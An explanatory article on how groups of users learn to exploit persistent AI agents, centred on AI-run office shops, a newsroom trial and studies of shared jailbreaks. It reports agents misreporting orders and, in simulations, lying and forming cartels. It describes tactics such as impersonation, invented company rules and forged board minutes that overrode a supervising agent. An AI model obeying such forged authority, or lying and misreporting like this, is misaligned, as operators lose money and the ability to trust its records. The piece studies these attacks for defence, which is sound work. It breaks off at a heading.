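# How groups of regular users learn to exploit a deployed AI agent over weeks

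## What does it mean for a group of regular users to exploit an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, it can set prices, send email or place orders. Some organisations now run agents for weeks with the same users, as a shopkeeper in an office or an assistant in a group chat. Over that time, some users find ways to make the agent do things the organisation does not want. Because the users know each other, the others can soon use a trick that one of them finds.

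In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees messaged the agent over Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, some of them persuaded it to hand out discount codes, and many others then got it to lower their own quoted prices based on those discounts. It gave away a few items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why the shop offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

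The employees had only asked for things, and then asked for what their colleagues had got, without anyone breaking into the system. Such settings are spreading. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

### Basic terms

An agent acts through tools, functions that the model can call. The shop agent had tools for searching the web, sending email, keeping notes and changing prices at the checkout. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and may change its instructions, tools and limits. The office shop's operators were Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. Regular users are a stable group of people, from a handful to a few hundred, who deal with the same agent repeatedly and can talk to each other.

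A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A month of messages and sales would not fit, so Anthropic gave the shop agent a way to write down its balances and expected cash flow and look them up later. These notes are part of the agent state, which is everything that outlasts one conversation, including memory files, prices, credits, promises and customer records. A persistent agent is one that runs for weeks and keeps such state.

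Sometimes the state includes the agent's own rules. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps memories and operating instructions in ordinary text files. The agents could edit all these files, so a conversation one day could change an agent's instructions the next.

Social engineering is manipulation through false claims, pressure or friendliness, without any technical break-in. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Much like a shop agent, the worker acts for an employer but hears all day from outsiders, some of whom will claim that a refund never arrived or threaten harm unless they get one.

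Prompt injection is a narrower term. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses it only when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, plants instructions in the conversation, for example in a web page that the agent reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's content as one run of text and predicts what comes next, without firmly separating instructions from information.

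A customer's false claim exploits the same weakness as prompt injection. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, but in the office shop the user manipulates the agent and the operator bears the loss. A defence that treats outside documents as untrusted but user messages as trusted would not stop the customer.

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. One-off red teaming happens once, for a fixed time, before or apart from real use. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that time limits generally ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two weeks is about half the time that the first office shop was open.

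### Four conditions

A tactic is a repeatable way to get the agent to do something its operator does not want. Exploitation is using a tactic to gain something at the expense of the operator or other users. One person can do this in a minute, but four conditions must hold for a group to get better at it over weeks.

- **The users return.** Someone who meets a refusal on Monday can try other wording on Tuesday, and someone who gets a free drink can ask for another.
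- **They can observe or tell each other.** A shared channel does this without any effort, since every reply to one customer is also a demonstration to the rest.
- **The agent or its configuration persists.** Configuration means the model with its instructions, tools and limits. An agent with no memory at all can meet this condition, because wording that worked yesterday will often work today on the same model under the same instructions.
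- **There is time for several rounds.** In a round the users try something, the operator reacts or fails to, and the users try again.

In each round, the response time runs from the first successful use of a tactic until the operator blocks it. Displacement occurs when users switch from a blocked tactic to one that still works. Something like displacement happened in the second phase of the office shop. Better instructions had made the agent give discounts less freely, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that colleagues had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

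Four cases show what the conditions include and leave out.

| Case | Users return | Users observe or tell each other | Agent or configuration persists | Several rounds | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone attacker with one clever message | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A viral trick among millions of strangers | Some do | Yes | The model does, but there are no common records | Yes | Often |
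| A hard but honest bargainer | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Twenty colleagues over a month | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they use a tactic |

David C gives the example of a lone attacker who applies for a job and hides an instruction in the CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. The applicant sends the CV only once. If the recruiter kept using the same system for a year, and applicants from one university compared notes and applied again, this would start to look like exploitation by a group.

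A trick that spreads virally among strangers is harder to exclude. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) describes how people posted ways around the rules of new chatbots on Twitter and Reddit, with the first failures public within hours of a release. Developers read the same posts and closed gaps. These users shared tactics more widely than any office could, and they also went through repeated rounds of finding gaps and having them closed. But they did not share an agent. Each person had a separate conversation, so what one obtained did not change the prices, promises or notes that the next person found. The case can therefore teach a good deal about how tactics spread, but very little about what builds up inside an agent that a whole office shares.

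The study by Shapira and colleagues resembles the example of the twenty colleagues. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with a set of persistent agents by email and on shared Discord chat servers, and found at least ten significant security breaches. An important difference from an ordinary office is that the organisers had encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents.

### Where bargaining ends

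A customer who bargains honestly meets most of the conditions but does not exploit the agent. One customer of the office shop pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. This was a true reason to lower the price, and a sensible shop owner would want to hear it. The agent kept its price, although other customers had talked it into discounts with much weaker reasons.

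Impersonation is clearly exploitation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes users who copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee. The agent saw only names, so it could not tell the two accounts apart, and it agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human had to approve every purchase.

Many cases fall between these two. In another of Andon Labs' shops, the agent announced a "happy hour" with everything at $1. When a customer asked about paying now for later purchases, it offered $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of those credits. The agent first recorded $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but when the customer asked it to redo the sum, it recorded $50,000. The customer had not lied about identity or price, and the agent had made the offer, but anyone could see that selling credit at a fiftieth of its value was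 against the interests of a business meant to earn a profit.

A workable test for exploitation is whether the operator would object after learning exactly what the user said and got. The operator would object to the impersonator and the buyer of $50,000 in credit, but not to the honest bargainer, although the buyer may deserve far less blame than the impersonator. The test is easy to apply when the operator has set an explicit rule, such as a ban on discounts. Andon Labs found that its agents gave discounts even when instructed not to. When the only instruction is to make a profit, people will disagree about whether getting a 10% discount on a bag of chips counts as exploitation.

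Repetition can also turn an ordinary request into exploitation. Asking a third time for a lower price is normal haggling, but it becomes a tactic once the customer knows that the agent always agrees at the third request, whatever reason the customer gives.

### Learning, sharing and accumulation

Suppose an operator finds that an agent gave away twice as much in its fourth week as in its first. Three processes could explain the increase.

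A person who uses the agent every day learns which requests it refuses, which it grants and how much pressing it takes to get a request granted. They would keep getting better at this even if nobody else used the agent.

Users who find a tactic share it with others who have never experimented, so the number of users who can exploit the agent grows faster than the number who have found a tactic themselves.

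The agent carries over credits, promises and notes from earlier conversations, and these change what later users can obtain, even a newcomer who has never spoken to another user. In the shop with the happy hour, a customer had asked the agent to include "trust" and "business" scores for the customer in every message. The agent was still including them when it sold the credits, and Andon Labs judged that it was focused far more on the scores than on profit.

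The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Clearing an agent's notes removes accumulated state but not what users have learned. Moving customers into private conversations slows sharing but does little against one skilled individual. In the discount story, all three may have contributed, though Anthropic's account does not separate them. Someone found that coaxing worked, colleagues could have seen the result in the channel, and earlier discounts served as a reason for later ones.

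### Amusement, gain and testing

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models, most of them outside any formal security team. They did it out of curiosity and for fun, with some concern about the harm the models might do, and they relied heavily on one another's discoveries. Office staff seem to have had a similar attitude, as Anthropic describes its employees as having fun while helping to red team the shop. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines and more than 500 users in the offices of AI and related companies, and it usually saw several attempts a day to fool the agents at each site. It welcomed these attempts as crowdsourced safety testing but conceded that this might reduce realism.

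The same person is often motivated both by amusement and by wanting to test the agent for the operator. The operator's interests are also mixed, because the free tungsten cube loses the shop money but gives the operator the research findings it wanted. The third motive is gain. Some Anthropic staff tried to buy gold bars from the shop below market value, though it is hard to tell how much they were joking.

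Motive probably affects how long exploitation lasts and how visible it is. People who do it for fun eventually lose interest. Anthropic, for example, noticed its staff's attacks on the shop slowing after many months and handed it to the Wall Street Journal newsroom for new ones. People who are joking also have reason to show others the trick, while people who profit have reason to keep going and keep it secret. The published cases come mostly from people who were playing or testing, so they may overstate how openly tactics spread and understate how long a profitable one would last.

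Laboratory evidence on gain is mixed and comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found that people cooperated as often with an artificial agent as with a human when they played once, but less often with the agent when they played repeatedly. Some refused to cooperate while expecting their partner to cooperate, which the researchers call exploiting the partner.

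In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated games against a chatbot built on GPT-5.2. Chatting before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, no lower than with a human partner. An office agent that takes instructions by chat more closely resembles the experiment with chat, which is some reason to think that most people would not exploit such an agent by default. Employees of AI companies are not entirely typical customers, as Anthropic notes about its own employees.

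### The state of the evidence

Most evidence about groups exploiting a persistent agent comes from case reports, usually by the people who built or ran the agent. These reports can show that something happened but not how often it happens, because they select striking episodes and rarely count failed attempts. Shapira and colleagues say explicitly that they set out to show that vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and not to estimate how often agents fail.

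No controlled study appears to have followed one group of users against one agent and isolated the effect of sharing. Both Prisoner's Dilemma experiments examined individuals who had no tactics to pass on. *Agents of Chaos* had a group and persistent agents, but no comparison group. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) had controls but no group of users. In one of its two studies, a user pressed an agent with increasing force to change an account's email address, which company policy allowed only after valid verification. The researchers ran 10,080 such conversations across seven models, all separate, with no returning users and no colleagues watching. To measure the effect of sharing, an experimenter would have to give identical agents to several similar groups for some weeks and let only some of the groups see each other's conversations.

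## What happened when offices and a newsroom had a shop run by an AI agent?

No one has run an experiment on how groups of regular users learn to exploit an AI agent over weeks. The closest thing is a series of real shops run by AI agents, which Anthropic and Andon Labs opened to the same customers for weeks or months at a time. The series began in spring 2025 with a small fridge in an office lunchroom, and by autumn 2026 it included a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In between, the Wall Street Journal hosted one of the shops in its newsroom for three weeks. The models and controls improved over that period, and the customers also changed their methods.

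### The first office shop

The agent in Anthropic's San Francisco office, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Andon Labs built the first version in about three days. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, its founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund said they had reused the code of a simulated vending business almost unchanged, replacing the simulated customers with real ones. They expected the agent to choose snacks based on its sales. Instead, staff messaged it on Slack to order unusual goods, which the founders had not planned for, and the agent tried to get whatever anyone asked for.

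One employee half-jokingly asked the shop for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other employees began ordering metal objects too. The agent quoted prices without looking up its costs. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. This happened without anyone deceiving the agent, because employees wanted the same unusual item and the agent guessed its prices.

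The discounts took more effort, at least at first, because a few customers had to persuade the agent to issue codes before others could cite them. The staff discount was 25%, and by one employee's estimate 99% of the customers were staff. The agent promised to abolish the codes, but they were back within days, so nobody had yet blocked the tactic.

Employees also tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances, but the agent refused from the start. It resisted dangerous requests much better than requests that were merely bad for business.

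The agent also ran the business badly when nobody was exploiting it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop's losses are therefore a poor measure of how much customers exploited the agent.

### Seven machines and a happy hour

By late August 2025, Andon Labs' seven office machines had passed $14,000 in total sales. According to the company's *Safety Report* (2025), the agents ran on six different models, and none had made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in.

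The largest sums in that account come from the happy hour, when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything, including special orders, for $1. One customer's $14 order consisted of a bundle for $10, three tungsten cubes for $3 and a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

The buyer of the $50,000 in credit, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, was building on an offer of $50 of credit for $1 that the agent had just made to another customer, Mark. Moments later, the agent let Ben pay the $1,000 price out of the new credit. It also deducted $13 for Ben's happy hour orders and recorded the balance:

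$50,000 − $1,000 − $13 = $48,987

By the agent's own record, Ben had now paid nothing and held nearly $49,000 in credit.

Andon Labs describes this as a direct loss of $49,000, but the loss existed only on paper. Store credit costs a shop money when somebody exchanges it for goods, and an office vending machine holds far less than $49,000 worth. In an urgent message to Andon Labs, the agent said that supplying everything customers had ordered would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. It later cancelled orders from the happy hour instead of filling them.

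Andon Labs does not report what happened to Ben's credit, or whether Ben ever paid the $1,000 in real money. In its message, the agent called the $1,000 a major cash injection, which seems inconsistent with its earlier record that Ben had paid in credit.

The agent kept including the trust and business scores that a customer had asked for. It gave Ben ten out of ten for both in every message while the deal got worse for the shop. When the agent reported to Andon Labs, it listed the customers' high trust ratings as the first result of the sale, ahead of the costs, so a customer's suggestion had become part of its account of how the business was doing.

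The agent sent that message only after somebody asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter the steady flow of exploitative requests, and that both well-meaning customers and Andon Labs staff could give these reminders. So some regular users help correct the agent while others exploit it.

A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A human reviewer blocked the email. The need for human approval had also stopped the $5 MacBook deal. In another case, an agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

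### A supervisor for the shopkeeper

Meanwhile, Anthropic and Andon Labs rebuilt the office shop. They moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The agent now had customer records, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering.

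Anthropic also required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

The shop also had a second agent, called Seymour Cash, which supervised the first as chief executive and was meant partly to stop the discounts and giveaways. It set sales targets, and its rules required its approval for all financial decisions and ruled out prices with a margin below 50%. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

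However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO agent turned down over a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or almost 90% of the total.

Anthropic gives these changes only as ratios, so they don't show whether the shop gave away less in total. A refund usually costs the shop more than a discount because it returns the full price. Suppose a shop had given 100 discounts worth $1 each and 20 refunds worth $5 each, for a total of $200. After the same percentage changes, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, for a total of $320. If it had started with only 5 refunds, the total would instead have fallen from $125 to $95. Anthropic suspects the business may have begun to make money despite the CEO agent.

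The shift from discounts to refunds and credits looks like one form of leniency replacing another, but it is unclear from the figures whether customers or the CEO agent caused it. Customers may have learned to ask for refunds once discounts became scarce, or they may have asked for leniency as before and the CEO agent preferred to grant it in another form. Either way, an operator who counted only discounts would have missed the change.

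The founders' account may explain why the supervisor was so generous. In the interview with Latent Space, Backlund said the CEO agent would first insist on margins. The shop agent would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and the CEO agent would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two would hold the same view. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Petersson guesses that both remained helpful assistants underneath, whatever roles they were instructed to play.

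### When the customers lost interest

Anthropic attributes the decline in unwise discounts partly to better instructions and partly to staff losing interest in asking for deals. An 80% drop in discounts is therefore not a reliable measure of how well any control worked, because fewer people may have been asking.

The staff moved on to more inventive tricks. Some employees persuaded the agent to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. As in the happy hour, a second user intervened, pointing out that a 1958 US law bans futures contracts on onions, and the CEO agent cancelled the plan.

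Later the attacks slowed down, and having an AI shopkeeper in the office became surprisingly normal. As Lichtenberg reported, Petersson told the magazine Fortune that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". The shop may have learned to resist its customers, or the customers may have stopped trying, and its accounts could look very similar either way. To find out which happened, someone has to bring in new customers who want to exploit it.

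### The vote for a chief executive

The CEO agent had no name at first, so the founders asked the shop agent to organise a vote. Petersson recalls that one participant suggested Jimmy Apples and convinced the shop agent that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had agreed that every Apple employee was voting for that name, so the agent added 164,000 votes.

Anthropic describes a smaller version of the same trick. An employee called Mihir proposed the name "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for it, and the agent accepted this without evidence. When the colleague suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent seems to have confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and it announced that Mihir now held the job.

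Petersson remembers the last step as more deliberate, with the winner persuading the agent that the vote was about the job itself and getting friends to vote accordingly. Anthropic writes that the people overseeing the project had to take back control, while Petersson says the human chief executive resigned the next day. In both accounts, the agent briefly treated a customer as holding the position meant to keep customers in check.

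### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, the Wall Street Journal agreed to host a machine and test the setups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine had a cabinet, a large fridge and a touch screen. It had no sensors or locks, only a camera that Stern had fixed to the top, so anyone could have taken a snack without paying. The journalists wanted to see whether they could persuade the agent to give them snacks for free.

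The first version of the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and the more they negotiated with the agent, the less it resisted.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, it played along and declared that everything would be free for one day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told the agent that it was breaking this rule and had to stop charging for goods, and it set all prices to zero.

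Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then, it was more than $1,000 in the red. Unlike the sums from the happy hour, this money went to goods that arrived, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to the second version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the CEO agent above it. The CEO agent ended the free promotion. For a while, the shop agent also turned down requests for lower prices and special items.

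Long then came back with a PDF that presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, which in this case included fun for the Journal's staff. Long had also forged notes of a board meeting that listed people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended the CEO agent's power to approve decisions and paused all for-profit sales.

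The shop agent passed this on to the CEO agent. They discussed it, and the CEO agent accepted the decision. Everything was free again.

The forgery exposed a weakness in the supervision that better instructions might not have fixed. The CEO agent heard of the board's decision from the agent it was supposed to supervise, and Stern mentions no separate record that either agent could have used to check who was on the board. Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that the agent's context window had filled up with conversation and it had lost track of its goals.

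### Which tactics built on earlier ones?

A group can defeat an agent repeatedly without getting better at it. If seventy people each try something different, a few will succeed by chance. A tactic builds on an earlier one only if it uses something the earlier one produced, such as a price, a promise or knowledge about the agent.

| Episode | What came first | What the later user took from it | Did it build on the first? |
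|---|---|---|---|
| Office discounts, 2025 | Some customers coaxed discount codes out of the agent | The discounts, as a reason to lower other prices | Yes |
| Happy hour credits | The agent offered Mark $50 of credit for $1 | The offer, multiplied by a thousand | Yes |
| Vote on the CEO's name | The agent counted 164,000 votes from absent people | Perhaps the idea of claiming other people's votes | Possibly |
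| Newsroom, first version | Long obtained a free day with a story about a Soviet machine | Nothing that can be seen in the account | Probably only a sequence |
| Newsroom, second version | The new CEO agent stopped the free goods | Knowledge of who now had the power to refuse | Partly |

The office discounts and the happy hour are the strongest cases of customers building on an earlier concession, because the later requests make no sense without it. Ben could not have asked for a thousand credits if the agent had not just invented them for Mark. In both cases, the agent also kept the earlier concession in place, so an operator who withdrew the old codes or the credit offer would have removed most of what the next customer needed.

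It is less certain that one person copied the other in the vote. Both falsely claimed to speak for absent voters in the same vote, which ran to hundreds of messages. But this is an obvious way to cheat in any informal vote, so they could easily have thought of it separately.

Barry's invented rule did not depend on Long's story, so it could have worked on the first morning. It may have worked more easily because the agent had already declared everything free for a day, but testing that would have required trying the same rule on an identical agent that was still charging customers.

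The forged board papers are the most interesting case of possible adaptation. Long aimed them at the new control instead of reusing the Soviet story. They named the CEO agent and suspended the power that stood in the way. Long's knowledge carried over when the model and setup changed. But nobody tried the papers on the first version, and an investigative reporter might have forged them anyway. The episode shows that one determined user could get past an upgrade within about two weeks, though it is weaker evidence that the newsroom as a group had learned how.

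### How far these cases apply elsewhere

The operators welcomed customers' tricks as testing, which more or less invited them to attack. Fewer people in an ordinary office would spend hours on 140 messages to get free crisps, so these trials probably exaggerate how often customers would attack an agent. They provide less evidence about whether an attack would succeed once somebody had a good reason to try.

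Another objection is that the customers were experts, which is true of Anthropic and most of Andon Labs' other sites but much less true of the newsroom. Petersson joked about how narrow a slice of humanity the first customers were. Journalists are practised at questioning people and recognising official documents, but the tactics that worked, a false rule and a fake set of minutes, required no technical knowledge of language models and would occur to many people without it.

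The setup was also easier to attack than a commercial product. Anthropic says that in both phases it added no sophisticated guardrails or classifiers (separate programs that check messages for signs of an attack) against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its own rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the one the public uses.

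This seriously limits what the trials can establish about current products, though the missing safeguards may not have helped much. They mostly screen for dangerous content, and the agent was already refusing dangerous requests in spring 2025. A board resolution in favour of free snacks contains nothing dangerous, so a safeguard would need information about who was really on the board to recognise it as an attack.

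The phases are also hard to compare because the model, the tools, the instructions and the supervisor all changed, and Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout. Meanwhile, the customers gained experience and lost interest. These overlapping changes make it impossible to attribute the shop's improvement to any one of them.

### The shops and cafés of 2026

Newer models seem to run the shops better. In the 2026 interview with Latent Space, Backlund said that the office agents had moved to the latest Sonnet model and that the shop agent had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. The CEO agent had to restrain it less and had taken over new projects, such as a mystery box. In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune, as Lichtenberg reported, that humans probably could not do much better with a vending machine. These are the operators' own judgements, and neither came with figures on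 how many manipulation attempts had failed.

A short test by outsiders supports this. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune used an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to order supplies, and immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to order firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor had an AI model write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead, mentioned senior colleagues by name, and told the agent to treat the request as officially approved. The agent rejected that request too.

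This refusal is not closely comparable to the newsroom shop's defeat by forged papers half a year earlier. The letter was apparently meant to obtain illegal goods, since Petersson's comment on the refusal was about how hard it should be to get them from an AI. The first office agent had also refused such goods. A forged document used to get free snacks would be a fairer comparison. The Fortune staff also had much less time than the newsroom.

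The trial revealed a different weakness. When dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference.

Andon Labs moved from offices to a street on 10 April 2026, when it opened Andon Market in San Francisco. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, a republished New York Times report, reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to make a profit. By late April, the shop had lost $13,000. In September, a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found $60,000 left and no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon.

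At least one customer tried to exploit Luna without success. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a visitor who tested the agent's limits by haggling over a $75 hoodie and asking how it set its prices. Luna did not reveal its margins, and the bargaining failed. However, this was a single visit by a stranger who had no colleagues to share tactics with and no earlier discount to cite.

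An agent's firm refusal to lower a price is also not always a good sign. It may have recognised a manipulation, or it may treat every customer harshly. In Andon Labs' simulated markets, Claude models have lied, avoided paying refunds and formed price cartels, as the founders discussed with Latent Space.

The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. By early May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. The known mistakes there were the agent's own. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

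None of these accounts mentions customers manipulating Mona, although Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that 50 to 80 people came in each day. Many came out of curiosity, and café visitors have less chance than office workers to see what worked for someone else. Any costs the agent caused seem to have fallen on the staff. One barista complained that Mona regularly asked him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket.

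In both businesses, the people who deal with the agent every day are its employees, so an incident at Andon Market is more relevant here than the customers' visits. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Petersson commented that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

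The worker seems to have tested other limits as well. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna first agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store, and Luna ordered the employee to stop because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

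This account comes from the employer and covers only one worker, so it can't show how a group adapts. Part of it is ordinary misconduct that required no persuasion. The case is still useful because, unlike people in the earlier cases, the worker was not an invited tester and had something to gain beyond amusement. Judging by the account, the worker's most effective method was to keep arriving late while the agent failed to apply a rule it had written itself.

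## How do users discover manipulation tactics and pass them on?

Usually, somebody in a group tries several versions of a request and finds one that works, and other people see the result. Some of them copy the tactic, and a few change it or combine it with another. Eventually enough people remember it that nobody has to discover it again.

No study has followed all five steps in a group that shares one agent. The evidence comes from forums where strangers trade jailbreaks, a contest with a cash prize, ordinary chat logs, and experiments on AI agents that copy each other. Together they suggest what speeds up or slows down each step.

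| Step | What speeds it up | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries variations | Free attempts, a reward | A fee for each attempt, boredom, settled habits |
| A success becomes visible | A shared channel, public transcripts | Private conversations, secrecy |
| Others copy it | Text that anyone can paste | Random variation in the agent's answers |
| Some modify or combine it | An update that stops the old version from working | An old version that still works |
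| The group remembers it | An archive or searchable channel | Members who leave, a new model |

A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so the same message can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a tactic works one time in five. A colleague who tries it once has an 80% chance of failing and may give up on it. But if ten colleagues try it once each, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Chance therefore hinders a person working alone more than a group that compares results. Group members can also wrongly credit a lucky success to some detail of the wording.

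### Jailbreaks shared in public

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the first year of public jailbreaking after ChatGPT's release in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Many were templates with a gap for the user's own question, so copying one took seconds. Commenters often discussed whether the jailbreaks worked.

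Shen and colleagues measured how many edits it would take to turn each jailbreak into each of the others, and used this to sort them into 131 families. About 91% of the families were small. On average, a small family appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families spread to seven places and 24 accounts over 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread a jailbreak once it has proved effective, and that this produces the variants. This is plausible, but a jailbreak could also spread because its author happened to post it in a busy forum.

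Some variants became much more elaborate. The earliest large family told the model to play a character without rules. A later family added false claims about a special operating mode and about the model's outdated knowledge, and its prompts were more than twice as long on average. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have been adding material to get past the new defences, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

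The November update cut the success rate of 71% of the tested jailbreaks to below 10%. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Because the researchers did the rewriting themselves, this shows that a small edit could revive a blocked jailbreak, but not how many users found such an edit.

Jailbreaks that first appeared on Reddit or Discord took an average of 23 days to reach websites. One family of jailbreaks that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. When a group shares one channel with its agent, tactics spread without these delays, but the operator can usually read the channel too.

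The website JailbreakChat gave users a shared collection of jailbreaks. Users voted for the ones that worked, and the most popular appeared at the top. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used 188 archived snapshots of the site to follow 76 jailbreaks through 2023, and found that one favourite gradually replaced another.

A program trained to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data missed more of them over the next nine months, with the share it missed rising from 0.2% to 5.5%. It still caught nearly 95%, so most later jailbreaks must have resembled earlier ones. Retraining it every week on its own judgements was enough to keep up with new jailbreaks.

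These results depend on estimates, because the researchers had no record of which jailbreaks people used. They inferred this from votes, assuming that novices would choose popular jailbreaks and that experienced users would choose those gaining votes fastest. According to Shen and colleagues, the site stopped updating after May 2023, so some of the later change may come from votes moving between old jailbreaks. The dataset also includes about 900 jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent.

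### Do the tactics become more sophisticated?

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats in more than two million conversations from six datasets. The differences in measures such as vocabulary, readability and how far the text could be compressed were mostly negligible. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages did not become more complex over time, while the models' answers became less toxic. The researchers conclude that users are stuck at a certain level of complexity, and they argue against the arms race that the longer prompts of 2023 suggest.

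The findings differ partly because the teams counted different things. Shen and colleagues studied texts people had published as jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if software rated the user's messages as toxic, whatever the user intended. By that definition, the newsroom's forged board papers would count as ordinary conversation, because a polite request for free snacks isn't toxic.

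The complexity of a group's messages is a poor measure of how much the group has learned. A false statement about a company rule is no harder to write than a true one, so a group could learn which false statements an agent accepts without its messages getting longer or stranger. An operator who looked only for unusual text would probably miss this.

### Learning from other people's failures

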